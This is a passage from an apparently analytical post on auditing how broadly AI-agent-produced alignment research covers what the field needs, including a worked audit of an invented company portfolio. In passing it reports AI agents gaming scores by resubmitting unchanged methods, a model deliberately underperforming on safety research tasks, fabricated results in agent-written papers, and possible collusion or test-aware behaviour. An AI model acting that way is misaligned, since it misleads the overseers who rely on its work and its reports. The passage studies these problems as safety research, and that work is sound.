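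frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly expects people to go on deciding which numbers matter. Handing the measurable tasks to AI could free them to imagine new threats and design new measures. The post also calls for one large benchmark of safety research on which companies would compete. That might well speed up the research, but it would also draw effort towards whatever tasks its designers included.

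Judging whether a body of research is broad enough may be among the hardest tasks to hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of its examples is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether the research is "sufficiently broad". An agent trained to satisfy people on such a task could learn to produce portfolios that look broad to them.

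Bowkis and colleagues also warn that many correct papers can support a badly wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% estimate that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.01%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, in which case the estimate should be about 5%. A count by topic would show ten studies of the model's aims but might have no row for tests of the assumption.

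Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, which share training data and often weights, and can produce more papers than people have time to compare.

### Whether agents converge on the same ideas

In its April experiment, Anthropic gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. When it repeated the experiment without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers did.

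The agents in August converged even more. Across all the runs, 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic describes these as methods already favoured in the research literature.

Some of this convergence was probably efficient. The agents could read one another's results, so they had good reason to build on whatever was working, and on two failures they switched techniques when another did better. The variety of their methods also had no clear relationship with their scores. Convergence may do little harm when the aim is to improve a known metric, but it matters more when the aim is to find out which metrics are missing.

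Convergence also depends on the instructions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran extra agents that could proceed only if a language model rated their method novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a separate behavioural test, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

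These findings concern methods. The best evidence about research questions comes from *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026). Tang and Yang used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. They began each run with five related papers and an instruction to propose something new. They then placed the ideas and human papers in a space where distance represents difference in meaning.

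| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in one research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. Switching models or agent designs did not add much variety, since ideas from different models were still more similar to each other than human papers were.

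The first two rows of the table are better evidence of narrowing than the third, whose measure favors popular questions, as the cut-off tests of link prediction do. The 10.5% figure is also hard to interpret because the main text gives no matching figure for human papers, many of which also apply a new method to an old question. Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced a narrower range of ideas than the others, so using a stronger model did not solve the problem here.

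*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes coding agents as methodologically diverse, but agents can analyse the same question in many ways without studying related questions.

Agents that choose their own research questions are still influenced by the instructions people give them at the start. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers without any research input from people, and AI reviewers rated them low on novelty and generality. The kind of research the agent did changed with the one or two sentences that set the area. An auditor therefore needs to see the instructions as well as the papers, since the instructions may have caused a gap in coverage.

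### What AI has done to the range of topics in science

Scientists have used AI tools for decades, so their publications offer a much longer record. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They identified 310,957 that used AI. To measure the range of a batch of papers, they turned each title and abstract into a point in space and found the distance from the centre of the batch to its farthest paper:

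$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here *p* is a paper's position and *c* is the batch's average position. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with one another.

Hao and colleagues say that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. They compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI. AI papers could cluster in one part of a field without changing what everyone else studies. The field's range would narrow only if scientists left other topics to join the cluster. That is plausible, because scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly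 five times as many citations, but Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause. Most of their data also predate language models, and they left out computer science, the field closest to alignment research.

AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data and had almost no relationship with a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. Ease of study similarly influenced which genes biologists investigated. The same pattern may hold in alignment research, where the equivalent of plentiful data for AI agents is a benchmark that returns a score within an hour.

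AI can also have the opposite effect by making neglected subjects easier to study. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that had no structural information before then with proteins that did. Basic research on the proteins without prior structural information rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. Early drug development did not shift in the same way, though it may later.

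The two findings are compatible because scientists who choose where to apply AI tend to choose topics that already have data, whereas AlphaFold supplied data on proteins that had none. This suggests that agents would improve coverage more by building measures for failures that have none than by lowering the cost of experiments on familiar failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose a system of this kind, which would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, though someone would still have to notice the examples.

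### The case that AI could widen coverage

The simplest argument is that agents cost less than researchers. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A budget of $15,000 would pay for 100 hours of a researcher's time or 3,750 hours of an agent's. A question with a small chance of mattering might never justify 100 hours of a researcher's time but could easily justify some of an agent's. *Automated alignment research abductively*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that the space of unaddressed alignment questions could shrink as AI improves.

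*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about AI. Its developers gave it nine topics and encouraged it to explore beyond them. In 417 hours it produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each, and 94 of them (57%) fell outside the nine topics. The largest group of these, with 13 papers, was on AI safety and alignment.

The agents could pursue only ideas that they could test automatically, without human annotation and within a fixed computing budget. Even with a larger budget, they probably could not have studied whether people become dependent on an agreeable chatbot. The papers were also weak. Volunteer experts gave them an average score of 3.17 out of 10, below the acceptance threshold of 6, and one of their most common complaints was that the experiments covered too few datasets or settings. Low-budget studies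 of this kind may show that a question is worth asking but do little to answer it.

Organisers can deliberately steer agents in different directions, as Anthropic did with its starting points. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) applies the same principle to a community of researchers, describing a system that recommends directions suited to each person while reducing overlap across the group. Less overlap should increase coverage if the extra directions lead to questions that matter, but spreading agents evenly over unimportant questions would also reduce overlap.

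### What existing audits have examined

No published audit seems to have compared a body of AI-produced alignment research with an outside list of what the field needs. Existing audits mostly assess quality. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), for example, examined 117 agent-written papers and their code and results, and judged that none met the standard of a leading venue. The FARS reviewers likewise assessed each paper separately.

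FARS comes closest to a portfolio that someone could audit for coverage, because its developers published the topic counts and kept the unsuccessful projects. The 166 papers cover 67 topics, but the list includes only topics that the papers fall into, so it cannot show a topic with no papers. Tang and Yang have an outside comparison, the work that human scientists published, but it would not reveal a question that both people and agents neglect.

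### A worked audit of an invented portfolio

An audit can combine the methods in the earlier sections. The company, numbers and results below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

An audit of coverage starts by defining the work to be counted. In a hypothetical case, a company's agents have produced 240 reports on alignment in a year. The auditor asks for everything, including failed and abandoned projects and the instructions that people gave the agents. Many reports describe small variations on one experiment, so the auditor groups those that test the same idea, which leaves 60 studies. Without this grouping, repeated work could make the coverage look broader than it is. In the real August study, 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating involved agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and a count of submissions would have included each attempt.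 The grouping fails if the company withholds a whole project, or if the agents describe one idea in so many different ways that nobody recognises the repeats.

The auditor draws up a reference list of questions from three outside sources: a survey of technical safety researchers, reviews of AI ethics, and a collection of incident reports and users' complaints. Merging duplicates leaves 12 questions. A published list, such as the Shallow Review's 13 problems, could serve as a fourth source.

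The categories must not come from the agents. If the auditor had asked them to sort their own work, they might have offered nine headings, each with at least one study, and coverage would have been 100%. The August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner has a milder form of this problem. It measured the variety of the agents' methods using categories that Claude Opus 4.8 had drawn up from the literature, and the agents ran on the same model. Lists from outside sources avoid this problem unless their writers also used that model.

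A person and a language model from another company independently assign each study to its main question, and they agree on 51 of the 60 studies. The studies cover nine of the 12 questions under the initial labels, but the only study assigned to conflicts between safeguards mentions them in just one paragraph. The coders move it to sycophancy, its main subject, which reduces coverage to eight questions.

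Double coding finds careless or ambiguous labels but misses mistakes that both coders make. Two copies of one model would probably agree more often than these coders while making the same mistakes. Song and colleagues found that even models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. A model may also invent details. In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a member of one research group pointed out that three of the group's listed outputs had working links but apparently made-up titles. A model could also be dishonest. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A person should therefore check the original studies behind any surprising label.

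**Measure recall.** The auditor checks the collection against the company's computing bills, which record the agents' work independently of their reports. The auditor picks 50 experiments at random from the bills and finds 45 of them in the collection, so recall is about 90%. The auditor then asks for the missing material and finds one more study, on whether agents from different developers collude. The agents had finished it but not written it up, because there was no benchmark on which to post a score. Coverage returns to nine out of 12, now with 61 studies.

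Overall recall could be 90% while recall for one subject is much lower, as happened here. The check would also miss work that uses little computing, such as a theoretical argument, and direct alignment work whose only output is a changed dataset.

Two panels weight the questions by importance, each dividing 100 points among them. One panel is made up of safety researchers and the other of people who use AI systems.

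| Question | Benchmark exists | Studies | Researchers' points | Users' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models agree with users' mistakes? | Yes | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Do they comply with disguised harmful requests? | Yes | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Do they say things they know to be false? | Yes | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Do they obey instructions hidden in documents? | Yes | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Do they treat social groups differently? | Yes | 5 | 3 | 12 |
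| Do they reveal private information? | Yes | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Do fixes survive further training? | No | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Do models behave differently when tested? | No | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Do agents from different developers collude? | No | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Does fixing one harm make another worse? | No | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Do people become dependent on chatbots? | No | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Can people still check research done by AI? | No | 0 | 14 | 6 |

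Weighted coverage is 78% using the researchers' points and 70% using the users'. The panels roughly agree about conflicts between safeguards, so the finding of a gap there is fairly reliable. They disagree about dependence on chatbots, which received 2 points from one panel and 16 from the other. The auditor should publish both sets of points instead of an average, and let the company say which it accepts.

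Coverage is also easy to inflate, because a single study counts as much as 15. At FARS's price of about $1,120 a paper, the company could fill all three blanks for under $3,400 and report 100%. If a question needs at least three studies to count, coverage is only seven out of 12, or 58%. That rule is still crude, since three poor studies may be worth less than one good one. In the FARS reviews, at least one reviewer flagged an integrity problem, such as fabricated results, in 28% of the papers. The auditor should therefore check the quality of studies before counting them, and should be wary if the company rewards its agents for coverage.

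**The agents' work leans heavily towards questions that were easy to score.** The six questions with benchmarks received 55 of the 61 studies (90%), but only 42% of the researchers' importance points and 58% of the users'. The other six questions received about 10% of the studies, which is between a sixth and a quarter of their share of the importance points, depending on the panel. The panels disagree about individual questions, but the imbalance appears with both sets of points.

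The company may still have chosen well. Agents might have wasted their time if assigned to questions that nobody knows how to measure, and human researchers might have been working on those questions elsewhere in the company. The auditor could ask for the human portfolio and repeat the count on both portfolios combined. If the same six questions still have almost no work on them, the company has a good reason to pay people to develop measures for them.

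The overlap between sources can be used to estimate how many questions the list is missing. Of the 12 listed questions, six came from only one source, four from two sources and two from all three. From these counts, Chao's formula estimates that at least 4.5 questions are missing, or 3 after a correction for the small number of sources. If four are missing and the agents have studied none of them, coverage is 9 of 16 questions (56%) instead of 9 of the 12 listed (75%).

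Based on the estimate, the list is probably incomplete, and a fourth source would be worth consulting. People who review the agents' raw logs for behaviour they can't explain would be a better choice than another panel of technical researchers, who might only repeat the first panel's questions.
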